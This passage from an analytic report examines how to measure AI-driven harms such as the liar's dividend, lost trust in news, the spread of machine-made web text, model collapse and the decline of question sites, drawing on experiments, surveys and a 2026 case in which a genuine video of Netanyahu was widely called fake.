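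Allen, Watts and Rand avoided this problem by randomising headlines in an experiment instead of comparing people who used Facebook with people who didn't. Persuasion trials do the same with conversations. These experiments can measure the effect of one more exposure on someone who has already had many, but not the combined effect of all of them. Paying people to give up chatbots for a few months would come closer to measuring that. But the participants would still live among people who use chatbots. If one of them wrote to the planning board by hand, the staff would give the letter no more weight than the other 40,000, so comparing participants with chatbot users wouldn't reveal that harm.

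## Measuring lost trust and the liar's dividend

Two of the three harms in the planning board's story, lost trust and the liar's dividend, are changes in belief. Researchers have studied both in randomised experiments, mostly with news reports and videos instead of letters.

The term "liar's dividend" comes from a 2019 law review article on deepfakes by Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, but politicians were already using the tactic in 2017. That year Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. An American mayor, Jim Fouts, called damaging tapes of himself phony, although experts had confirmed them. A denial can also help the person making it even if no one believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a commander on trial for war crimes who claims that someone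 cloned his voice may delay the case and force an expensive dispute between experts.

### How much a false denial helps a politician

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report the first experiments on whether the tactic works. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans. Each participant read about an embarrassing or insensitive remark by a real politician, except that some groups in two of the studies watched it on video. The four politicians, two from each party, were neither in office nor running for it. The scandals were real, but the researchers wrote the politicians' responses. In four of the studies the politician either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend,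 vote for and donate to the politician.

The false claim came in two versions. One appealed to uncertainty and drew on remarks such as Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's "You can forge anything these days". The other tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents.

| Scandal and false claim | Compared with | Effect on support, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, uncertainty | Silence | 0.17 (four studies pooled) |
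| Text, rallying | Silence | 0.21 (four studies pooled) |
| Video, uncertainty | Silence | Not significant in 2021 or 2022 |
| Video, rallying | Silence | Not significant in 2021; 0.14 in 2022 |
| Text, uncertainty | An apology | 0.10 |
| Text, uncertainty | A plain denial | 0.06, not significant |

A single statement has a fairly large effect when the scandal is reported in text. In the first study, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation.

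Both claims worked on nearly everyone, although Schiff and colleagues had expected the uncertainty claim to work best on independents and the rallying claim to work best on the politician's own party. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party. It is less clear why the claims worked. If they create doubt, people should be less sure that the scandal happened, but three of the studies found no such change. The last study asked more clearly whether the politician had said the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36% with either claim. Some people may also have liked a politician who fought back, whatever they believed about the remark.

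The results for video are reassuring but not very precise. With about 420 people per group in 2021 and 715 in 2022, the experiments could reliably detect effects down to about 0.19 and 0.15 standard deviations, by the formula from the ballot measure example. A dividend half as large as the one for text could easily have gone unnoticed. The wording also differed, since the politician denied a text report but claimed that someone had fabricated a video. Even so, the gap between text and video in 2021 was statistically significant, so video probably was harder to deny at the time.

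A false claim did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence. Compared with an apology, it lowered trust by 0.12 standard deviations, but so did a plain denial, by 0.09, probably because an apology raises trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

These experiments measure how much a denial helps the person making it, not how much AI has added to that benefit. The liar's dividend for text already existed in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and a plain denial worked nearly as well as a claim of misinformation. Schiff and colleagues suggest that liars may gain no more than they used to, or that widespread distrust may now help plain denials too. The experiments can't show which is right because all the participants lived in the same distrustful society.

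### Tests of video since 2022

The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% by late 2022. A Brookings article by the same researchers suggests that false claims that real videos are fake may work better as awareness grows. There seems to be only one later experiment on video, with data from early 2024.

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. The instructions said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, those who read the apology rated the politician's leadership at about 3.0, and those who read the false claim rated it at about 4.2. The group that read the false claim also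 rated the clip almost a point higher on a scale of technical manipulation.

That is a large effect, but apologizing for being drunk at work means confessing to it. The belief that someone had manipulated the clip accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, and the confession may account for much of the rest. The study had no group whose politician stayed silent, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the confession, and it therefore doesn't contradict the earlier null results. It again found no fall in media trust, though it could reliably detect only effects above 0.42 standard deviations.

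Nobody seems to have repeated the test since tools such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 made realistic video easy to produce. This is strange, because the test costs little to run and the result may well have changed.

### Less trust in a newspaper and more visits to it

The best non-survey evidence on trust comes from a field experiment with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German daily. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes the main results, and Campante and colleagues presented an update in July 2026. The experiment gave 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, a short picture quiz in February and March 2025. Half had to say which pictures AI had generated. The other half saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say which countries they came from. The first group got 28% of the answers right, close to the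 25% expected from guessing among the four options, while the second group got 88%.

The quiz showed people how hard it is to tell AI-generated content from real content. It raised their concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations, including their trust in the newspaper that ran the quiz. But over the next three days, they visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the comparison group. After five months, their subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

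The update shows that the change in trust was small. The fall of 0.1 standard deviations was in an index of six outlets and platforms. Trust in each one separately fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, and trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 from 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers and declined over the following weeks. Light readers did not change their habits.

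Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and choose among sources by comparing them. Suppose 98% of a newspaper's pictures are genuine, compared with 85% of those in a social media feed. Convincing fakes then spread, and the figures fall to 96% and 65%. A reader should trust both sources less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 13 points to 31, so it makes sense to rely on it more. The argument holds only if the newspaper can keep out most of the fakes.

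The trust data fit the model only loosely. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by fewer points than trust in Instagram or the tabloid *Bild*, but trust in TikTok fell by just as little, perhaps because it was already close to zero. The quiz may also have worked as an advertisement, since the newspaper was telling readers about a problem it offers to solve. Nearly all the participants already paid for a source they trusted, and people without one might give up on news after the same lesson.

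A follow-up survey of 1,683 different people in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. The sample was large enough to detect another rise of 0.3 in concern, so the effect seems either to fade or to occur only in some groups of readers. A fall of 0.05 in trust would have been too small for the survey to detect.

The same problem affects the experiments on denials. Detecting a fall of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, but the largest comparison of media trust by Schiff and colleagues had about 1,260. They found that a false claim left media trust unchanged, but they could have missed a fall as large as the German one. Even a large enough survey would need to measure more than trust, because the quiz would have looked harmful judged by trust alone and beneficial judged only by visits.

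### Warnings and doubts about real footage

The quiz was in effect a warning, and governments and schools give many such warnings. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that they can lead voters to distrust all political videos. Grohmann and colleagues cite two further studies in which awareness of misinformation made accurate news seem less credible. A 2020 experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick suggested that deepfakes themselves can also lower trust in news, because they often leave viewers uncertain rather than deceived.

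People don't always express doubt when researchers ask about it directly. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments with deepfakes of people who seemed to admit to wrongdoing. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to call the video fake, yet they judged the person less guilty. A specific warning that this video was a deepfake convinced more viewers, but the video influenced even those who believed the warning. Researchers would miss both effects if they asked only whether the video was fake.

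In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning made viewers rate a deepfake as more likely to be fake and less reliable. That sounds like success, but the viewers may have become better at spotting fakes or simply more suspicious of everything, and an experiment that shows only a fake cannot tell which. Separating the two requires real videos as well, and a method called signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems such as reading radar screens. Let *H* be the share of fakes that viewers call fake, and *F* the share of real videos that they call fake. Then

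*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2,

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The first number, *d*′, measures the ability to tell fake from real and is 0 for someone who guesses. The second, *c*, measures a general tendency. It is positive if a viewer leans towards believing videos and negative if the viewer leans towards disbelieving them.

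The numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | *d*′ | *c* | Correct if half are fake | Correct if 5% are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 70% | 79% |
| After a general warning | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 | 70% | 61% |
| After a better generator appears | 50% | 28% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 61% | 71% |

The warning in the second row makes people more suspicious but no better at telling real videos from fake ones. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 80% in an experiment that showed only fakes, but would not change in one with equal numbers of real and fake videos. On a website where 5% of videos are fake, the warning would be harmful because viewers would misjudge twice as many of the genuine ones. The warning's overall effect therefore depends on how common fakes are, and estimates of that are rough.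 The forensics expert Hany Farid thinks half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, but the figure for a careful newspaper's site must be far lower.

Many studies report overall accuracy, which mixes viewers' ability to tell real from fake with their tendency to favour one answer. *Is this real?* lists earlier results that range from chance to 65% for still images of faces and from 58% to 89% for videos. A separate figure for real footage is more useful. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers correctly identified only about 64% of real clips and called the rest AI-generated. That figure can't establish the bias towards suspicion that the paper infers from it unless we also know how often viewers recognised fakes. If they also recognised 64% of the fakes, their *c* would be zero, and they would be bad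 at the task without leaning either way. The viewers also knew that some clips might be fake, which, as the paper notes, can itself make people doubt real ones.

### When disbelief is reasonable

A fall in trust can be a correction. If 10% of the clips in someone's feed are fake and they believe 99% of them, they ought to believe fewer. To find out whether people doubt a kind of source too much, researchers have to compare how much people doubt it with how often it is wrong. People who took the German quiz learned that they could not recognise a generated picture by looking. That gave them good reason to trust unsourced pictures less, but little reason to trust *Süddeutsche Zeitung* less, since the reliability of the newspaper's pictures depends on how well it checks them.

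However, even reasonable disbelief can be a loss. As in the example of the filmed bribe, viewers who correctly give a video less weight also learn less from it. Whether their doubt is justified matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Better information can help people who doubt more than the facts justify. But if their doubts match the facts, the fakes have caused the loss, and persuading people to be more trusting would only make them easier to fool.

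*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this idea to define the liar's dividend as the probability that a reasonable viewer should give to a genuine recording being fake when it has no digital signature showing where it came from. Suppose 90 of 100 recordings are genuine and cameras start to sign 80 of those. Of the 20 left unsigned, 10 are genuine and 10 are fake. The chance that an unsigned recording is fake has risen from 10% to 50%, though the number of fakes hasn't changed. Signing therefore protects people who sign their recordings but makes a genuine recording from a witness's old phone less credible.

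Averages can also hide unreasonable doubt. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments in 2020 with 5,724 Americans. The results fit a pattern in which people doubt scandals that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence. Someone who believes every scandal video about the other party and none about their own could still have the right average level of trust. A good test would therefore report belief separately for videos that viewers welcome and those they don't.

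### Counting real footage that people call fake

Fact-checkers mostly count fakes, so their figures are of limited use for measuring the liar's dividend outside experiments. *What's the harm?* (2026), from the British charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. The charity's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* analyses 112 examples of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation. Neither figure includes genuine footage that someone has dismissed as fake.

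WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspicious material to forensic experts. According to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), about a third of the submitted cases involve authentic material that political actors or confused audiences have wrongly called AI-generated. In one case, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a genuine recording of his campaign speech as doctored.

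This is good evidence that the problem occurs in many countries, but very weak evidence of how common it is. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* explains that journalists and fact-checkers bring the force material they already suspect. If they send in 30 clips and ten are genuine, the genuine share is a third whether those ten came from a thousand genuine clips in circulation or from ten million. The share can also rise because fakes have become so obvious that nobody bothers to send them. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* also reports that 36% of the cases the force had analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor recording quality.

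The count also combines people who lie with people who are honestly mistaken, which are different problems. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, distinguishes a politician who alleged a deepfake to protect his reputation from members of the public who mistook authentic footage for a deepfake because they were inclined to believe that a commander had died. The two are often hard to tell apart. eWeek's *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real* reports that Donald Trump blamed AI for a video that his own staff had said was real, and an outsider can't know whether he was lying or mistaken.

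In the best-documented case of 2026, people dismissed a real video as fake, although the person in it wanted them to believe it. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reconstructs the events. On March 12, during the war with Iran, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu appeared in a video address. In a blurry still from it, one hand seemed to have six fingers, a widely known sign of AI. Users concluded that the video was fake and that Netanyahu was dead. One such post got nearly five million views, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust*. Fact-checkers showed that the apparent sixth finger was the edge of the palm. But Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the fingers as evidence.

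Netanyahu then released a video of himself ordering coffee at a café near Jerusalem and showing both hands. Users mistook the effects of video compression for signs of AI, and Grok labeled this video a deepfake too. IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* reports that the café confirmed the visit. BOOM sent the video to WITNESS, and three independent teams of experts found no significant evidence of manipulation. A third video the next day drew the same claims because a ring seemed to vanish from Netanyahu's finger in some frames. Users also called it fake in X's Community Notes, which are meant to correct misleading posts.

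The case shows that disbelief can survive strong evidence and can arise without a liar. It doesn't show how many people disbelieved the videos, because view counts don't measure belief. Rumours that a leader has secretly died are also much older than AI. Many users doubted the footage without Grok's help, but its false answers contributed to the doubt. Those answers were individual outputs, and a tester could have looked for that kind of mistake before release.

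### What a developer could measure before release

The two most useful measurements are how often people mistake generated media for real and how often they mistake real media for generated. A developer can show one group genuine clips mixed with clips from the unreleased model, matched for subject and length and compressed as a social network would compress them. A second group sees the same genuine clips mixed with the old model's output. Each group's error rates are used to calculate *d*′, which measures how well people distinguish generated clips from real ones, and *c*, which measures how reluctant they are to call any clip generated. If *d*′ is lower in the first group, the new model's fakes are harder to recognise. A lower *c* in that group means that seeing them has made people more suspicious of clips in general.

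This test is feasible. If viewers normally believe 80% of genuine clips, detecting a fall to 75% takes about 1,100 people per group, even if each person judges only one clip. The developer should not tell viewers to look for fakes, and should include some questions about what happened in the clip, to detect doubts that viewers don't report. The developer should also test each way of making video separately, because in *Synthetic Realities* people recognised clips that started from a still image more easily than clips made from a written description.

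A chatbot's verdicts on footage need a similar test. The tester collects genuine footage that people have wrongly called fake, including compressed and blurry clips, adds some fakes, and asks the model about each one. The tester should measure both how often the model calls genuine footage fake and how often it calls fakes genuine, because a chatbot that calls everything genuine would never repeat Grok's mistake but would endorse every fake. The tester should also record how often the model answers that it can't tell, which is often the right answer for a blurry still.

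Measuring how far a new model increases the liar's dividend is much harder. The developer would need four groups of people, one for each combination of being exposed or not to the model's fakes and hearing or not hearing a politician's false denial. If exposure raised the denial's benefit to the politician from 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations, detecting the change would take about 12,600 people per group, or some 50,000 in all. That is more than three times the total in all five experiments by Schiff and colleagues. A large company could afford such a study, but it would measure only the effect of hearing one denial once.

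Grohmann and colleagues note that nobody knows whether repeated denials become more effective or eventually backfire. A test before release also cannot forecast how many fakes people will make with the model, which politicians will adopt the tactic, or how quickly newspapers and camera makers will adopt signatures. The moving baseline is a problem here too, since *d*′ can fall only a little if viewers could hardly recognise the previous generation of fakes. A developer who ran all these tests in early March 2026 might have learned how often viewers take a genuine clip for a fake, but could not have known that the next clip mistaken for one would be a video showing that a prime minister was alive.

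## Measuring a polluted information supply

The third harm in the planning board's story, pollution of the information supply, concerns the material itself more than anyone's beliefs about it. It has at least four measurable parts: how much of the material is machine-made, how often that material is wrong, how much of it people see, and how much it damages the institutions that produce and check knowledge. These can vary independently. The 40,000 letters were all machine-made and accurate, but they damaged the board's consultation. A website full of invented medical advice that nobody visits has a high error rate but does almost no harm.

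Researchers have made the most progress on the first part, largely because published text is easy to collect.

### Counting excess words

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) applied to words a method that demographers had used to estimate the death toll of the Covid pandemic. The demographers compared all deaths with the number they expected from earlier years, so they didn't have to decide what each person had died of. Kobak and colleagues took 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and calculated the share that contained each word in each year. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get an expected share for 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, so at least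 4.5% of abstracts had probably gone through a language model.

Something other than language models could have made a word popular, as the pandemic did with "remdesivir". But the words that rose during the pandemic were almost all about content, while those that rose in 2024 were almost all about style. Combining 222 of the rarer style words raised the lower bound on the share of abstracts edited by a model to 11.1%, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0%. The true share must be higher, since a model can edit an abstract without using any of these words.

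Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the lower bound into an estimate. Let *q* be the share of documents that contain a marker word, *h* the share that would contain one if nobody used language models, *m* the share among documents written with a model's help, and *β* the share of documents written with such help. Then

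*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, and so *β* = (*q* − *h*)/(*m* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't exceed 1. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so *β* was at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. With a big enough set of marker words, nearly every document that a model helped to write contains at least one, so *m* is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true value. In simulations by Holzwarth and colleagues, the method came within two percentage points of the true value.

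They applied it to 1.19 million full papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 showed signs of a model's help. This figure counts a paper in which a model polished one paragraph the same as a paper it wrote entirely. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

The weak point is *h*. In a hypothetical case, 98% of papers contain a marker word and the old trend predicts 80%, which makes *β* 90%. But if scientists have picked up the models' style and 95% of unaided papers would now contain a marker word, *β* is only 60%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the trend becomes less reliable with time since 2022. They think changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, and point out that over 70% of respondents in one publisher's 2025 survey said they used models for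 help with writing. Not everyone accepts the method. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a paper whose title is the objection that lexical change "is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence".

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Excess vocabulary suits a large collection of similar documents with a long history. For the web as a whole, researchers mostly use detectors, which are programs that classify a text as human or machine-made. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-made texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The share of texts it flags, the apparent share, mixes correct flags with false ones. Removing the expected errors gives

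true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the formula for *β* in other symbols, because a list of marker words is a crude detector with sensitivity *m* and a false-positive rate of *h*. The correction can be large. The table assumes a detector that catches 90% of machine-made text and flags 12% of a collection:

| Specificity | True share | Share of flags that are false |
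| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 12.4% | 7% |
| 95% | 8.2% | 38% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 81% |
| 88% | 0% | 100% |

So a headline figure of 12% means very little without the specificity, and a developer's advertised specificity may not hold on real web pages.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found a good way to measure how often a detector mistakes human writing for machine-made text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, going back to January 2019. Very little machine-made text was published before 2022, so the researchers could treat nearly all flags on earlier pages as mistakes. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human-written test texts. On the pre-2022 pages, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, perhaps because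 it was reacting to site templates.

The corrected estimate is that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

That range seems to me to understate the uncertainty about the web, because so much depends on a single detector.

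The second detector, which the researchers ran on pages with English text, did well on standard test texts but barely beat chance on real web pages. Sensitivity is harder to check than specificity because nobody has a set of ordinary web pages known to be machine-made, so the researchers took it from labelled test collections. In those collections, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text and 36% of non-English text. The non-English examples came from models from 2023.

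### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give very different figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. The marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles, according to Axios's *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Jonas Dolezal and colleagues examined newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

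| Survey | Material | Machine-made or machine-edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of all kinds, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half (mainly AI-written) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
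| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |

Much of the variation comes from what each team sampled. Search Engine Journal points out that Pew's sample included forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less use for AI than in articles. The age of the pages matters too, because a page from 2015 can't contain ChatGPT's writing. The 35% figure for recent pages is uncertain because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and, as Pew Research Center notes, those pages are not a random subset.

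None of this explains why two teams with the same archive and the same detector got 10% and 33% for English pages a month apart. Pew didn't correct for detector error, but doing so raises its 10% only to about 13%, assuming a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of roughly 1%, the share of pages its detector flagged before ChatGPT existed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with little text, about 42% of the total. Doing the same to Pew's sample would raise the corrected figure to 22% if every machine-made page were among the longer ones. The rest of the gap probably comes from where each team set the detector's cut-off and from the statistical model. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, "between a tenth and a third" is a fair summary for English pages.

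The trends also differ. Graphite found that the share of new articles written mainly by AI had stayed at about half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found the total share rising faster than before. The total share can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off, because new pages come to outnumber old ones, but its growth should slow. Instead, that growth nearly doubled. Either the AI share of other kinds of page is catching up with that of articles, or Graphite's detectors are missing text from newer models.

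### How much of it people see

Counting all pages equally gives a page from a dog-walking service in Louisville the same weight as one from the Internet Archive. Visokay and colleagues therefore sorted sites by PageRank, a measure of how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group of sites and 27.5% in the lowest. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time in the highest-ranked group, which holds only about 4% of pages. The group figures imply that this reader would find AI text on between 16% and 21% of the pages they visited, compared with 24% when all pages count equally.

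People don't follow links at random, and much of what they read is missing from Common Crawl, which doesn't capture pages behind logins or content inside apps. *Study finds nearly half of all LinkedIn long posts are AI-generated* (Moore, 2026) covers LinkedIn, which the web surveys largely miss. The surveys also leave out conversations with chatbots, although everything a chatbot writes is machine-made and somebody usually reads it.

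### Whether more machine-made text means more harm

A large share of machine-made text is not in itself a harm. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models helped with 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from countries where most are. Much of this is presumably scientists getting help with a foreign language, which is good for them and their readers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics papers, concludes that a model's help is not simply a sign of lower quality.

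The effect of machine-made text on the rate of factual errors depends on how accurate the text it replaces was. If a quarter of all pages are machine-made and 10% of those contain errors, compared with 8% of the human pages they replaced, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point. If the replaced pages had more errors than the machine-made ones, the overall rate falls. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made the web less accurate, though they could have missed a small decline. They did find evidence that it had made the web's content less varied in meaning and more positive in tone.

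The objection is right about accuracy, but not all harm comes from inaccuracy. The letters to the planning board contained no errors, yet they did damage because a letter had been a sign that a resident cared enough to write one. The machine-made share directly affects the value of such signs. In the Red Book's terms, prevalence is part of exposure assessment and can't replace hazard identification.

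Full Fact and the University of Westminster have made the most detailed attempt to judge the harm of individual items. They examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Using their model, they first judge whether an item leaves people with a substantively false or misleading understanding, or is wrong only in some narrow respect. They then judge whether it could cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as riots, financial loss, damage to health or changes in political attitudes.

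Ninety-four of the 112 items were substantively misleading, but only 46 had real potential for specific consequences. The other 66 had little or none. An item can count as potentially harmful because of its direct effect or because it adds to the effect of repeated exposure to similar claims. The second criterion is unusual and useful because it covers a false story that would change nobody's mind alone but is the twentieth of its kind. But analysts using the model have to judge how much the twentieth story adds, and their results describe potential harm, not measured harm.

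The results can't show how common such material is. Full Fact calls the sample a snapshot, and all 112 items were misinformation, so the 84% that were substantively misleading is not a share of all AI-made content. The sample excluded accurate AI-made text and true material used misleadingly without AI. Such use of true material is more common than outright fabrication, according to a report described in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

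### Models that learn from machine-made text

Pollution could also compound, because developers train new models on text from the web. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a small language model on human text, then training each later model on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations drifted into nonsense, a decline known as model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each generation's training data.

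Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year why the method of mixing matters. In a simple statistical model, suppose training on a fixed amount of noisy human data produces an error of 1. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, every round adds another 1, so the error after ten rounds is 10. If each generation instead trains on all the data so far, human and synthetic, the error after *n* rounds is at most

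1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

After ten rounds the value is 1.55, and it never exceeds 1.65 no matter how many rounds follow. The paper's experiments with real language models showed similar stability.

The web is closer to the second case, since old human pages mostly stay available and developers can keep copies, so the jackrabbit outcome is unlikely. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found a milder problem in simplified models, where even a small fixed proportion of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from bringing further improvement. Some researchers call this collapse too, which partly explains the disagreement over whether collapse is a danger. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, say that the severity depends on access to fresh human text and on how developers choose their training data. Fresh text matters because old copies can't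 supply facts about new events.

Search creates a faster loop than training because a chatbot that looks things up can repeat a false page on the day it appears. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that citing documents can give an answer authority even when the documents don't support it. When Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fakes and false claims circulating online, multiple models gave misinformation, some of it after the charity had published its own checks, so a correction on the web was not always enough. The chatbots' wrong answers can then end up on new pages.

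### Question sites, Wikipedia and publishers

People need a reason to keep writing new text. The best causal evidence that chatbots weaken this reason comes from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum that banned answers written by ChatGPT. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) compared it with Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Relative to these forums, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced users also posted less, so beginners' questions alone do not explain the fall. The average quality of posts hardly changed.

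The comparison makes this convincing. Stack Overflow was already losing users, so a simple before-and-after count would have overstated ChatGPT's effect. The result may not apply to every community. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no similar decline in programmers' groups on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8% in a year. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of chatbots, because people were also turning to social video. Liang Lyu and colleagues came closer to a causal estimate by comparing articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the subject with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's writing lost more views and edits after its release. This shows that some people substitute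 a chatbot for Wikipedia, but not how much of the total decline that substitution explains.

The evidence on publishers mostly concerns the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In browsing data from 900 Americans in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed a summary and 15% when it didn't. Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, and those questions may always have produced fewer clicks, so the data doesn't prove that summaries halve the clicks. Researchers can measure the effect of the summaries by randomly hiding them from some users. To find damage to the supply of knowledge, they also have to show that publishers with fewer visitors go on to employ fewer reporters or check fewer facts.

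### Tracing text to a developer

Even a perfect count of machine-made pages wouldn't show which companies' models produced them. The detectors used in these surveys estimate only whether AI was involved, and many texts have passed through two models and a human editor. Splitting the total according to each company's share of users would be a poor way to estimate this, because people who publish thousands of pages probably choose cheap or freely downloadable models more often than ordinary users do.

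Watermarks could help measure how much text comes from AI. In one common design, the program uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before it picks each word, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured halves. In a 200-word text, a human writer would use about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability of a human writer using 140 by chance is less than one in ten million. If every developer had its own key, surveys could estimate each one's share of text separately.

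Such a detector has almost no false positives, so the detected share can be corrected by dividing it by the detector's sensitivity. If 6% of new pages carry a developer's watermark and tests show that 60% of watermarks survive normal editing, the developer's models contributed to about 10% of new pages. But paraphrasing removes many watermarks, short texts have too few words for the detector to work, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch the watermark off. A low count could therefore mean that text from the developer's models is rare or that users are good at hiding it.

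Provenance records attach a signed history to a file. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Industrialized Deception* that the main standard, C2PA, now covers live video and plain text, and that Google has built it into its Pixel phone cameras. These records can show which tool made a file, as long as nobody strips them out, but they don't show whether the content is true. They can also expose activists who need to stay anonymous. Loth and colleagues also cite research in which disclosing AI authorship made readers trust the text and its author less, so honest developers and writers may lose trust that others keep by not disclosing.

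### What a developer could forecast before release

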